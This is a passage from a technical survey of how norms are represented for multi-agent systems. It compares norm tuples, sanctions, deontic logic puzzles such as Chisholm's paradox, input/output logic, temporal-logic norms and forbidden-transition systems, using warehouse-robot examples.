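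Oren and colleagues instead express sanctions as further norms, such as the clause that obliges the garage to pay. López y López and colleagues do both. Their norms list punishments and rewards, but the addressees are not responsible for carrying these out. When an agent violates a norm, a second norm, the enforcement norm, comes into force, and its goals must include every punishment that the first norm lists. For example, if students must pay for their university accommodation, another norm must state what the hall managers do when a student refuses. Students can see from the list what punishments to expect, and the enforcement norm limits what the managers may do. Rewards can work the same way, as when an employer must pay employees who have done their work.

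*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* argues that putting the sanction in a slot of the norm ties the two too closely, because the right response also depends on the circumstances. NPL(s) therefore has separate sanction rules with their own conditions. In one example, Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails, her obligation ends as unfulfilled, even in an emergency, but a rule creates a fine of 20 for her only if there is no emergency. Another norm gives Bob two seconds to apply the fine, which a surcharge multiplies by 10, so Alice owes 200. If Bob does not act in time, another rule creates a sanction to remove him from the system.

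Some agent has to enforce the last sanction by removing Bob, and that agent could also fail. Aldewereld and colleagues accept that such chains of enforcement can become long in theory. In practice, they end the chain by assuming that an institution's own enforcing agents generally follow its rules, because the institution designed those agents.

Aldewereld and colleagues use a frame with slots for the norm itself, a violation condition, the mechanism that detects violations, the sanction and the repairs. Sanctions punish the agent, while repairs restore the system, which punishment alone would not do. If the robot hits a shelf while speeding, a fine for its owner would be a sanction and restacking the shelf would be a repair.

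When a violation lasts for several states, the designer must also decide how many sanctions to apply. The robot could owe one fine for the whole trip, one for each period of speeding or one for each state. If it owes one for each state, the total depends on how often the monitor takes a reading. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* introduces logical operators for violations partly so that designers can reason about repeated ones.

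### Which parts a tuple needs

In their survey of work on conflicts between norms, Santos and colleagues find no consensus about which parts a norm should have. All 33 approaches they list have a modality, a regulated behaviour and an addressee. Only 19 appear in the table of further parts, which covers activation and deactivation conditions, rewards, sanctions, contexts and constraints on variables. Seven of these have a single entry, and none has more than four.

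The figures make the other 14 approaches look somewhat simpler than they are. The table includes only kinds of activation condition that more than one approach uses, and at least three of the 14 use other kinds. The 33 approaches are also not independent, since several come from the same research groups.

One format in the survey has six parts: the modality, the context, the entity, the behaviour, and the times when the norm starts and ends. The example norm obliges an intermediary in a share sale to agree to the terms of the contract. It applies in the USA from noon until one second before midnight on the same day. The table compares this format with three others.

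| Part | Oren and colleagues | Dell'Anna and colleagues (2018) | López y López and colleagues | Six-part format in Santos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | obligation or permission | O or F | none | deontic concept |
| When it applies or starts | activation condition | condition | context | activation condition |
| What it requires | normative condition | φ | normative goals | behaviour |
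| When it ends | expiration condition | deadline | none | deactivation condition |
| Who must comply | target | none | addressees | entity |
| Who benefits | none | none | beneficiaries | none |
| Exceptions | none | none | exceptions | none |
| Consequences | further norms | sanction | rewards and punishments | none |
| Place or organisation | none | none | none | context |

López y López and colleagues can leave out the modality because they treat a prohibition as a goal to avoid. They classify norms as obligations, prohibitions, social commitments or social codes by other features, such as how they arise, how long they last and which parts they include. Their format excludes norms that always apply, since the context must contain at least one fact. To require a robot to be slow at all times, the operator would have to invent a fact that is always true.

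A format can sometimes express a feature even where its cell is blank. A designer can move exceptions into γ, replace an addressee with a variable such as robot(R), and turn sanctions into further norms. The start and end of a norm are harder to represent without separate fields, because the state t3, {aisle}, does not show whether the robot has recently met someone. A three-part tuple can handle this only if the state stores that information.

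For example, the operator could add an atom, alert, which is true when the robot is in the aisle and either a person is there or alert was true in the previous state. Alert is true at t1, t2 and t3, so the robot violates ⟨O, alert, slow⟩ at t1 and t3, as in the stricter reading of the trip. For the achievement reading, an atom, owed, could be true from the start of the norm until the robot has been slow, and the norm would be ⟨F, ¬aisle, owed⟩. No sensor can detect such atoms, so a program has to update them. Activation and expiry conditions let the designer leave these updates to the software that tracks norms. Writing the norm in a temporal logic, whose formulas describe whole traces, also avoids the extra atoms.

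Replacing sanctions with further norms also makes activation conditions harder to evaluate. The activation condition of the garage's fine clause refers to a violation of the repair clause, so the program has to work out the status of the repair clause first and can no longer rely on facts about cars and payments alone. If two clauses each depended on the violation of the other, the program might be unable to evaluate either. Norms that apply only after a violation have also caused well-known difficulties in deontic logic.

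## Norm tuples compared with sentences of deontic logic

A designer could store the speed norm as a single formula of deontic logic, such as (aisle ∧ person) → O slow, instead of a tuple that contains two ordinary formulas. Deontic logic has rules for deriving new obligations from old ones, which may make it more powerful than the tuple. However, philosophers doubt that norms can be true or false, as logical formulas normally are, and conditional norms have been a persistent problem for deontic logics.

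### Jørgensen's dilemma

In 1938 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described a puzzle, which Karpov (2013), in *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma*, quotes. It consists of three claims that each seem true but cannot all be true:

- Only sentences that can be true or false can be premises or conclusions of an inference.
- Commands and other norms are neither true nor false.
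- Some commands follow from other commands.

The usual example of the last claim is "Keep this promise", which seems to follow from "Keep your promises" and "This is one of your promises".

One response is to apply the logic to statements about norms. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, contrast the command "John, leave the room!" with the statement "John ought to leave the room". The statement can be true or false, depending on whether someone with authority gave the command. The formula O p could stand for such a statement, but the usual models of deontic logic contain no commands. In standard deontic logic, O p is true when p holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation, and the model does not record which norm makes those alternatives ideal.

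Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, complain that logicians routinely apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms, although these words normally apply to things that are true or false. "Not" is the worst case, because the negation of "Slow down!" could be a command not to slow down or the absence of any command. This ambiguity does not arise for a tuple, which is a record and not a formula, so a designer cannot put ¬ in front of it.

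Only the two conditions in a tuple are true or false. The norm itself doesn't need a truth value, although a report that the robot has violated the speed norm can be true. The program can also handle the promise example. Given the fact promise(p1), it replaces X with p1 in ⟨O, promise(X), kept(X)⟩ to create a norm instance that requires kept(p1).

This deals with only part of the puzzle, because Jørgensen noted that one *or both* of the premises may be commands. The promise example combines a command with a fact. But "Go and help your neighbours" and "If you go, tell them you are coming" are both commands, and together they seem to imply "Tell them you are coming". A program that only tests tuples against states cannot derive that conclusion.

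### Three formulas for a conditional norm

Deontic logicians have written conditional norms in three main ways, each with its own drawbacks.

| Formula | Meaning | Unwanted result | Inference it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ → Oν | if γ is true, ν is obligatory | true for every ν when γ is false | from Oγ to Oν |
| O(γ → ν) | it is obligatory that ν holds if γ does | true for every ν when γ is forbidden | from γ to Oν |
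| O(ν ∣ γ) | ν holds in the best situations where γ holds | γ is always obligatory given γ | from γ to Oν |

The formula γ → Oν is true whenever γ is false, so (aisle ∧ person) → O ¬slow is true when the aisle is empty, as if the robot had a duty to speed past people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, logicians who favour this form usually replace the arrow with a stronger conditional, of the sort Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis made famous.

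O(γ → ν) has the fault that von Wright found in his early system, where a ban on carrying glass commits a robot that carries it to doing anything at all. The formula also doesn't let a robot that has just met someone in an aisle derive that it must slow down. O((aisle ∧ person) → slow) and the fact aisle ∧ person do not together imply O slow, because the robot and the person might not be in the same aisle in the ideal situations.

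O(ν ∣ γ) expresses a dyadic obligation, meaning that the operator O takes two formulas. Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 that the formula is true when the best situations satisfying γ all satisfy ν. Neither an empty aisle nor a ban on γ makes it true. It also allows exceptions, so the robot can be obliged to be slow beside a person but fast beside a person during a fire alarm, provided that the best situations contain no alarm.

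However, the best situations in which γ holds are always situations in which γ holds, so O(γ ∣ γ) is true for every γ. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, explain that this makes violations hard to represent. O(slow ∣ ¬slow) can never be true if the robot can be fast. The obligation to be slow therefore disappears when the condition is that the robot is fast, which is when a monitor should report a violation.

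*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice between the first two formulas by translating both into the same constraint, which checks possible situations but derives nothing from them.

### Chisholm's puzzle

The best-known test of these formulas is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

- A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
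- If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features. The requirement of silence is a contrary-to-duty norm, meaning that it applies once the man has violated another norm.

The wording suggests the formulas O go, O(go → tell), ¬go → O ¬tell, and ¬go. They lead to a contradiction:

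1. Standard deontic logic allows anyone to infer O q from O p and O(p → q). From O go and O(go → tell), it follows that O tell.
2. From ¬go and ¬go → O ¬tell, it follows that O ¬tell.
3. Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that O p and O ¬p are never both true, so the formulas are inconsistent.

Writing both conditionals the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If O is outside both conditionals, O(¬go → ¬tell) follows from O go. If O is inside both, go → O tell follows from ¬go.

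Pigozzi and van der Torre consider a repair in which the conditionals hold necessarily, which makes the four sentences consistent and independent. But the man's failure to go still implies O ¬tell, so in every ideal situation he helps his neighbours without telling them he is coming. This is strange because he ought to tell them if he goes.

The same problem arises in other examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a duty to keep a promise and a duty to apologise for breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version adapted from Prakken and Sergot, in which there ought to be no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs if there are no dogs, and there ought to be signs if there are dogs. This version mentions no actions or differences in time, so adding agents or time to the logic does not solve the problem in general.

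With dyadic obligations, the norms become O(go ∣ ⊤), O(tell ∣ go) and O(¬tell ∣ ¬go), and there is no contradiction. In the best situation, the man goes and tells his neighbours he is coming. If he stays at home, silence is better than a false message. But the best situations do not change when he decides to stay, so the logic still implies that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and does not imply that he ought to keep quiet.

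### Chisholm's puzzle as three tuples

The puzzle contains three norms:

- the go norm, ⟨O, ⊤, go⟩
- the tell norm, ⟨O, go, tell⟩
- the silence norm, ⟨O, ¬go, ¬tell⟩

The sentence "He does not go" describes the state and needs no tuple. With two atoms there are four states.

| State | Go norm | Tell norm | Silence norm | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {go, tell} | complied with | complied with | does not apply | 0 |
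| {go} | complied with | violated | does not apply | 1 |
| { } | violated | does not apply | complied with | 1 |
| {tell} | violated | does not apply | violated | 2 |

The program derives neither O tell nor O ¬tell, so no contradiction arises. The table is also a sensible guide for a man who stays at home, since he incurs one violation if he keeps quiet and two if he sends a false message.

The number of violations does not measure how bad a state is. Arriving unannounced and failing to help each count as one violation, although most people would consider the second much worse. A designer who wants to rank states has to add weights or fines. Dyadic logic does not supply a complete ranking either, since the puzzle's sentences are compatible with several rankings. Parent and van der Torre observe that the sentences leave open whether going without telling is better than telling without going.

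The simple conflict test, which checks whether any state complies with both norms, also handles contrary-to-duty norms poorly. The go norm and the silence norm apply together whenever the man stays at home, and every such state violates the go norm. The program would therefore report a conflict, although the man can avoid violating either norm by going.

Parent and van der Torre define one obligation as contrary-to-duty with respect to another when its condition contradicts what the other requires. Here the condition ¬go contradicts go. A program can check for this first and report a conflict only if the agent can comply with each norm separately in the states where both apply. The warehouse conflict between the speed norm and the ban on slow loaded robots still counts as a conflict under this stricter test, because the robot can comply with either norm alone.

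### Input/output logic

Input/output logic, with its pairs (a, x), lets a program derive obligations without treating norms as true or false. *Input/output logics* (2000) describes four operations for doing so. If G is a set of pairs and A is a set of facts, the simplest is

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))),

where Cn(A) contains everything that follows from A in ordinary logic. A program can calculate it in three steps:

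1. Find what follows from the facts.
2. For each pair (a, x) whose condition a is among the results, collect x.
3. Find what follows from the collected formulas.

Suppose the warehouse has the speed norm, (aisle ∧ person, slow), and a light norm, (slow, light), which requires a slow robot to have its warning light on. The facts are aisle and person, which imply aisle ∧ person, so the program collects slow. It does not collect light, because slow is so far only an obligation and not a fact. Pigozzi and van der Torre define O x as true when x is in the output. Since slow is in the output, the statement "the robot ought to be slow" is true, although the norm behind it is neither true nor false.

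The output also includes weaker formulas such as slow ∨ carry. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention a famous example, Ross's paradox, in which "You ought to mail the letter" implies "You ought to mail or burn the letter". A robot should not treat slow ∨ carry as a separate instruction, since it could then pick up a load instead of slowing down.

The other operations add rules for handling the pairs. "Basic" output allows reasoning by cases. If loaded robots must be slow and unloaded robots must be slow, basic output makes slow obligatory even when the program does not know whether the robot has a load. "Reusable" output treats obligations as conditions for further obligations. With reusable output, the program can derive a duty to have the warning light on:

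1. (slow, light) is the light norm.
2. (aisle ∧ person ∧ slow, light) follows, because a norm also applies under stronger conditions.
3. (aisle ∧ person, slow) is the speed norm.
4. (aisle ∧ person, light) follows from lines 2 and 3.

The last step uses cumulative transitivity, the rule that (a, y) follows from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y). The remaining operation combines this rule with reasoning by cases.

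All this depends on keeping facts separate from obligations. Makinson and van der Torre report that if basic output also copies the facts into the results, those results are exactly what ordinary logic derives from the facts and the if-then sentences a → x. The norms then function like descriptions of the world again.

Chisholm's puzzle is a problem here too. Given the fact ¬go, simple output contains go and ¬tell, as in the repair that uses necessary conditionals. Reusable output adds tell, which contradicts ¬tell. Since everything follows from a contradiction, every formula becomes obligatory. Makinson and van der Torre therefore look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. In this case the program discards the go norm, and the remaining norms imply that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

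That is the right advice, but the output no longer includes the duty to go. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this loss of violated obligations the drowning problem. A program that needs both the advice and a record of the violation also has to test the original norms against the state.

Makinson and van der Torre also worry that the result depends on how someone writes the norms. In another example adapted from Prakken and Sergot, a cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have a fence and a warning sign. The cottage has a dog. If a single pair forbids the fence and the dog, the program discards that pair and requires a fence and a sign. If separate pairs forbid the fence and the dog, the program finds two largest sets of norms, one that forbids the fence and one that requires it. Makinson and van der Torre remark that splitting such norms in advance "looks suspiciously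 like hacking", although it can help in other examples.

Counting violated tuples has a similar weakness. With a joint ban, a dog with a fence and a sign produces one violation, while a dog with neither produces two. With separate bans, both situations produce two violations, so the count no longer gives a reason to build the fence.

### Factual and deontic detachment

Detachment means deriving a particular obligation from a conditional norm. In factual detachment, if p is true and q is obligatory given p, then q is obligatory. Deontic detachment reaches the same conclusion if p is obligatory and q is obligatory given p. In Chisholm's puzzle, factual detachment gives a duty to keep quiet and deontic detachment gives a duty to tell, so a logic that allows both without restriction produces a contradiction.

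According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians tended to divide into two camps over factual and deontic detachment. Critics of factual detachment consider a man who will kill his mother, and who ought to do it gently if he does it at all. Factual detachment implies that he has a duty to kill her gently, even though he can still avoid killing her. Critics of relying on deontic detachment alone ask what use a conditional obligation is if nothing follows when its condition comes true. A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled and the agent can no longer change it.

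Tuples support factual detachment, meaning that the program creates an instance requiring ν when γ becomes true. But the program does not derive new obligations from existing ones, which matters when an agent has to prepare for something it ought to do. The encyclopedia points out that Chisholm's man would typically phone before setting out. While he is still at home, go is false, so the tell norm does not apply and the silence norm forbids the call. A program that checks the tuples one state at a time would report a violation if he phoned ahead. The designer could fix this by replacing go with an atom for "he will go today", but the program would then need information about his plans.

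Adding the missing obligation by hand as ⟨O, ⊤, tell⟩ brings the puzzle back. When the man stays at home, this norm requires him to tell and the silence norm requires him not to, so the two conflict. Parent and van der Torre discuss a safer form of deontic detachment that derives the combined duty O(go ∧ tell). The corresponding tuple, ⟨O, ⊤, go ∧ tell⟩, does not conflict with the silence norm under the stricter test, because nobody can comply with the combined duty by staying at home. For this solution to work in a logic, O(go ∧ tell) must not imply O tell, although logicians usually accept such inferences.

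Deontic detachment is less convincing when the two obligations belong to different agents. Pigozzi and van der Torre repeat an example from Makinson in which John owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must give John a receipt if John pays. It would be absurd to conclude from John's obligation to pay that Peter must write the receipt now. With tuples, Peter's obligation begins only when John has paid. Waiting for the payment is often the better default in an open system, where agents cannot rely on each other to comply.

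### Interlocking norms

Designers can make one norm depend on another without any rules for deriving obligations. In what López y López and colleagues call interlocking norms, compliance or non-compliance with a primary norm triggers a secondary norm. Their enforcement norms are a special case. Examples of secondary norms are an airline's duty to provide accommodation for passengers when their plane cannot take off and the garage's duty to pay a fine for a late repair.

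A three-part tuple can express the connection in its context condition. The robot violates the speed norm when aisle ∧ person ∧ ¬slow is true, so the operator could add a norm that requires a speeding robot to sound its horn:

⟨O, aisle ∧ person ∧ ¬slow, horn⟩

A robot that speeds past someone with its horn on complies with the horn norm but violates the speed norm. The program records one violation instead of two, and does not derive that speeding with the horn on is acceptable.

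Copying a formula in this way can cause mistakes when the norms change. Suppose the operator exempts loaded robots from the speed norm but forgets to update the horn norm. A loaded robot would then have to sound its horn when driving at a speed it is allowed to use. A context condition that refers to the speed norm by name would avoid this, but the program would have to check the speed norm first, as it does with the garage's repair clause.

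Interlocking norms cannot fully replace deontic detachment. If the operator requires the warning light when a robot complies with the speed norm, the light becomes obligatory only once the robot is slow, whereas with reusable output it becomes obligatory as soon as the robot *ought* to be slow.

### The case for a full deontic logic

Some questions about norms are hard to answer by testing states. For example, a legislator may want to know whether a set of norms is consistent for someone who has done nothing wrong. For input/output logic, Pigozzi and van der Torre cautiously define a set of norms as coherent from the start if it produces no contradiction when there are no particular facts. Chisholm's norms pass this test under all four output operations, even though the go norm and the silence norm fail the simple conflict test for tuples.

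Deontic logic can also establish what follows from a rulebook, which helps an editor remove redundant norms. With tuples, an editor could delete a norm if every state that violates it also violates another, but this can remove norms that are not redundant. It correctly deletes a norm that loaded robots must be slow beside people, since the speed norm already covers them. But it also deletes Chisholm's silence norm, because the only state that violates it, {tell}, also violates the go norm. Without the silence norm, a man who stays at home has one violation whether or not he misleads his neighbours.

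The deletion repeats an error from standard deontic logic, where O(¬go → ¬tell) follows from O go. Pigozzi and van der Torre offer a better criterion, under which a norm is redundant only if adding it never changes the constrained output, whatever the facts. The silence norm does change the output, because without it the man has no duty to keep quiet when he stays at home.

A derivation can also explain why a duty holds. If an inspector asks why a robot ought to have its warning light on, the four-line derivation identifies the two norms responsible. It also shows that withdrawing the speed norm would remove the duty for a robot that is still fast. A norm instance gives only one norm and the facts that triggered it, which is not enough to explain a duty that depends on a chain of obligations.

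Deontic formulas can also express norms that depend on other norms. The rule "If robots must be slow in an aisle, managers must allow more time for deliveries there" has an obligation in its condition, whereas γ normally contains only facts about the environment. A designer could add an atom for "robots must be slow here", but someone would have to update it whenever the norms changed.

These advantages depend on choosing suitable inference rules, and Parent and van der Torre conclude that no single deontic logic suits every application. A monitor that only reports violations does not need such rules. Since an obligation ⟨O, γ, ν⟩ contains the same information as the pair (γ, ν), the operator can store norms as tuples for monitoring and apply an output operation to them when someone needs to know what follows from them.

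## Norms on histories and transitions

The two conditions in a norm tuple each describe a single state, so a norm that depends on earlier events needs extra atoms or tracking software. The alternative is to define the norm over sequences of states or over the transitions between states. In their survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan distinguish norms about states, norms about actions and norms about patterns of behaviour. Temporal logic can express all three, while sets of forbidden transitions are mainly useful for norms about actions.

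### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary formulas. Engineers use it to specify how hardware and software should behave, and programs called model checkers can test whether every possible trace of a system satisfies an LTL formula.

A formula is true or false at a position on a trace. At position i:

- Xφ ("next") is true when φ is true at position i + 1
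- Gφ ("always") is true when φ is true at i and at every later position
- φ U ψ ("until") is true when ψ is true at i or later, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, that one
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true when φ U ψ is true or Gφ is true

Of the two kinds of "until", only U requires ψ to become true eventually. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. These definitions assume that traces never end, so a finite trip needs an extension, such as repeating its last state for ever.

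### The speed norm as three formulas

In the five-state trip from the discussion of longer tuples, the robot enters an occupied aisle at normal speed (t1), brakes (t2), speeds up after the person has left (t3) and drives out (t4). Each of the three readings of the speed norm has its own formula.

| Reading | Formula | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Slow whenever a person is in the aisle too | G((aisle ∧ person) → slow) | false |
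| Slow from the meeting until the robot leaves | G((aisle ∧ person) → (slow W ¬aisle)) | false |
| Slow at least once before leaving | G((aisle ∧ person) → (aisle U slow)) | true |

The first two formulas fail at t1, where the robot is fast beside someone. The second would be false even if the robot had entered slowly, because it speeds up at t3 while still in the aisle. The third is true because the robot is still in the aisle at t1 and is slow at t2.

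The choice between U and W matters in the last two formulas. With W, a robot may stay in the aisle for ever as long as it is slow, whereas slow U ¬aisle would also oblige it to leave. In the third formula, U means that a robot violates the norm if it stays in the aisle for ever and never slows down. Replacing U with W there would give the same verdicts as the rule of Dell'Anna and colleagues, under which nobody can violate an obligation before its deadline arrives.

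A robot that is fast throughout the aisle and slow in its first state outside still satisfies the third formula. The operator can exclude this case by writing aisle U (aisle ∧ slow).

The operator X makes it possible to count steps, which the tuples of Dell'Anna and colleagues cannot do. For example, this formula gives the robot one step to brake:

G((aisle ∧ person) → X((aisle ∧ person) → slow))

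A robot that shares the aisle with someone in two successive states must be slow in the second. The trip satisfies this norm, but a robot that takes two steps to brake violates it. Longer time limits are awkward to write in LTL because it has no direct way to specify a number of steps. A limit of fifty steps requires fifty nested uses of X or an extension of the logic.

### One verdict for a whole trace

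*Evaluating Compliance* (Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues, 2018) defines a trace as compliant with a formula exactly when it satisfies the formula. It joins multiple rules with ∧ and tests the combined formula. A robot that speeds past one person therefore gets the same verdict as one that speeds past a hundred. A monitor that tracks tuples can count violations, and under the second reading it finds two on the trip, at t1 and t3.

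Counting the positions where the part inside G is false does not solve this. For the second formula, these positions are t1 and t2. The robot is slow at t2, but slow W ¬aisle is false there because the robot is too fast at t3. If the robot had driven slowly beside the person for three states instead of one, the count would rise from two to four, although the robot would still be too fast in only two states.

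Dastani, Grossi and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. Their programming language recomputes the current violations after every action and applies sanctions immediately. In their example, a passenger on a station platform without a ticket gets a €10 fine. The fine is represented by an atom, fined10, so imposing it a second time changes nothing and repeated fines are not counted.

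*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* distinguishes repeated violations with an operator that stores the current time in a variable. Later parts of the formula can use that variable, so the formula can link each violation to its own deadline and punishment.

A single verdict is enough for some purposes. For example, a designer who wants to prove that a robot never speeds past anyone does not need to count violations. Chesani and colleagues point out that the same LTL formula can be used to test a recorded trace or to prove in advance that a system will always comply.

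### Agents that adapt to temporal norms

An agent that joins a new group has to turn the group's norms into actions. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a rescue robot that surveys a room and must report this to the other searchers before it goes to another. The paper expresses "φ before ψ" as ¬(¬φ U ψ), which rules out ψ happening without an earlier φ.

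A program cannot act on this formula directly, so they translate it into simpler rules. Let r mean that the robot has surveyed the room it is in, and let w be a new atom that means "waiting":

- r → ¬go
- r → (w ∨ notify)
- w → X ¬go
- w → X(w ∨ notify)

While the robot is waiting, it must not go to another room, and at each step it either notifies the others or continues to wait. The atom w serves the same purpose as "alert" did for the three-part tuple, so a program that has to carry out the norm still needs the extra atoms that temporal logic avoids.

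van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, use only rules about the present and the next state. They leave out rules that require something to happen eventually, so a program can check every norm on a single transition. At each step, the program does the first of these things that is possible:

1. It takes an action that the agent would have chosen anyway and that complies with the norms.
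2. It takes any other available action that complies, including waiting.
3. It stops the agent.

An agent weakly complies if every step before it stops is lawful. Under this program, every agent weakly complies with every set of norms, but this guarantee is limited because an agent can weakly comply by stopping before it meets its obligations. Suppose a care robot must leave the room as soon as the patient's family enters, and must hold a device as soon as the physician asks. If both happen at once, the robot stops, so it weakly complies without leaving the room or holding the device.

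Strong compliance requires every step on every infinite trace to be lawful, so an agent can no longer comply by stopping. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent strongly complies exactly when it never reaches a state from which every possible future contains a conflict. A conflict occurs when the norms require an action that the agent cannot perform, require an action that they also forbid, or require two actions at once.

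They also prove that, assuming an agent performs one action at a time, some agent could strongly comply with a set of norms exactly when the norms are satisfiable. Satisfiability is a weak test. The care robot's two norms pass it, because a trace on which the family never visits and the physician never asks for help satisfies both.

More usefully, they identify three types of norm set that are safe:

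- If the norms only forbid actions in the next step, every agent can strongly comply, because it can always wait.
- If the norms only require actions, an agent can strongly comply when it is able to perform each action whenever the norm applies, and no two norms apply at the same time.
- If every norm requires one action before another, every agent can strongly comply, although it may do so by waiting for ever and performing neither.

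The care robot's norms fail the second condition because the family can enter just as the physician asks for help. The designer could restrict the first norm to cases where the physician has not asked for help, but would then have to decide that the physician has priority.

The speed norm illustrates the limits of the guarantee. A norm that only bans accelerating beside a person is safe for every robot, but one that requires braking, and so also covers robots already moving fast, is safe only if the brakes work. The program also checks only the current state and the next one, so a robot with broken brakes could drive into an occupied aisle before detecting that it cannot comply, even though it could have waited outside.

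### Temporal norms for planning

Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, translates norms into formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) so that an agent can consider them while it builds a plan. She argues that a planner needs information about the order of events, which ordinary deontic formulas lack. LTL formulas express this order, and some planning tools already accept them as constraints on plans.

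Panagiotidi starts from a tuple with six parts: a role, an activating condition, a maintenance condition, a discharge condition, a repair condition and a time limit for the repair. In one example, the norm applies when a citizen is driving and ends when they stop. Until then, they must not cross a red light, and if they do, they must pay a fine of 100 within 50 units of time.

The time limit is difficult to express in plain LTL. The formula ◇φ ("eventually φ") means that φ is true now or at some later position. Many authors write this operator as F, which here already stands for "forbidden". Panagiotidi adds a version with a limit, ◇≤t φ, which is true when φ becomes true within t steps. Each state on the trace counts as one unit of time, so the driver has 50 steps to pay.

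She treats each instance of a norm separately. An instance is active until its discharge condition becomes true. If the agent breaks the maintenance condition, the instance becomes violated, and a repair makes it active again. If the time limit passes without a repair, the instance fails. The norm as a whole counts as fulfilled only if all its instances do, so the overall result is still yes or no, but the planner also has the status of each instance.

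The planner looks for the plan with the best balance of costs and benefits, so it may choose to break a norm and repair the violation. For instance, a courier in a hurry might cross a red light and pay the fine. This is appropriate if the fine reflects the harm, but if the fine is too low, the planner will break the norm too often.

### Norms as forbidden transitions

A designer can also write norms about single steps. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) starts with the set R of all transitions that a system can make. A normative system is a subset η ⊆ R of forbidden transitions. To implement it, the designer deletes these transitions and checks whether the system achieves the intended objective with the remaining ones, R \ η.

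Forbidden transitions can express norms that conditions on states cannot. Suppose the operator forbids the robot to speed up beside a person. For an unloaded robot that stays in the aisle, the forbidden transition is

{aisle, person, slow} → {aisle, person}.

The robot can also reach {aisle, person} lawfully, when someone steps in front of it while it is moving fast. A three-part tuple can distinguish the two cases only if the designer adds an action atom, such as one for accelerating, to the state.

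Under one of the norms that Ågotnes and colleagues discuss, whether a state is lawful also depends on how it was reached. Four people at a conference share a printer, two scanners and three PCs. Anyone who has everything they need must give it all up on their next turn. A person who needs the printer and a PC may have only a PC if they have just picked it up, but not if they had both and returned only the printer.

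A transition covers only two consecutive states, however. Under the second reading of the speed norm, the step from {aisle, slow} to {aisle} is unlawful if the robot has met someone on this trip and lawful otherwise, but the two states do not include that information. A set of forbidden transitions can therefore express this norm only with an extra atom, which an LTL formula does not need.

#### The lawful exit

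The definition also requires R \ η to contain at least one transition out of every state, so that the system always has a lawful next step. This requirement can reveal conflicts that the test on pairs of tuples misses, because R contains only possible moves. For example, the speed norm conflicts with the ban on being slow while loaded if the robot can neither put down its load nor leave the aisle in one step. If each norm is a separate normative system, the robot has a lawful move under each system alone, but no move that is lawful under both.

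Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues warn in *The Simple Normative Systems Language* that combining two reasonable systems can create such a dead end. Even then, the warehouse as a whole may have a lawful transition, since the person could walk away. Their language therefore protects agents better than the basic definition does, because it requires every agent to have a lawful option in every state. *Changing the Rules of the Game* also avoids dead ends, by redirecting prohibited transitions to their starting states.

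Listing transitions is impractical in a large system because even twenty atoms give about 1.1 trillion pairs of states. Ågotnes and colleagues instead write rules of the form "condition disables actions", such as "aisle ∧ person disables accelerate". Such a rule is close to a prohibition tuple with an action in place of ν. The shorter notation makes it harder to check whether one normative system is at least as permissive as another. This check takes polynomial time if both systems are explicit lists of transitions, but it is PSPACE-complete in the rule language, so no efficient general method is known.

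#### When some agents disobey

Because each transition has an agent who causes it, a designer can delete only the forbidden transitions of the agents expected to comply. Ågotnes and colleagues use this to find out whose compliance matters. In the conference example, the objective is that everyone repeatedly gets all the equipment they need. The norm achieves this if and only if both people who need the printer comply and at least one of the other two does too. Either of the first two could keep the printer for ever, and the other two could together keep both scanners.

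A tuple can identify who has broken a norm, but it does not contain the model of possible moves needed to decide whether a given group's compliance is sufficient to achieve an objective. This problem is co-NP-complete, so solving it can be slow. Part of the difficulty is that additional compliance can sometimes defeat an objective. For example, if the objective is to keep some outcome possible, one more person obeying the norm may remove the only way to reach it.

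### Governatori's objection

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that temporal logic might not be suitable for real norms, because it can give the wrong verdict on a legal case. His example is a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. If someone collects personal information illegally, destroying it before accessing it is a defence.
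3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information without accessing it. The destruction excuses the offence of collecting the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

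To express the act in LTL, he needs a formula for permission. He reaches it in three steps:

1. A prohibition on A means that A never happens, which is G¬A.
2. A permission is the absence of a prohibition, which is ¬G¬A.
3. ¬G¬A is equivalent to ◇A, so permission for A means that A happens at some time.

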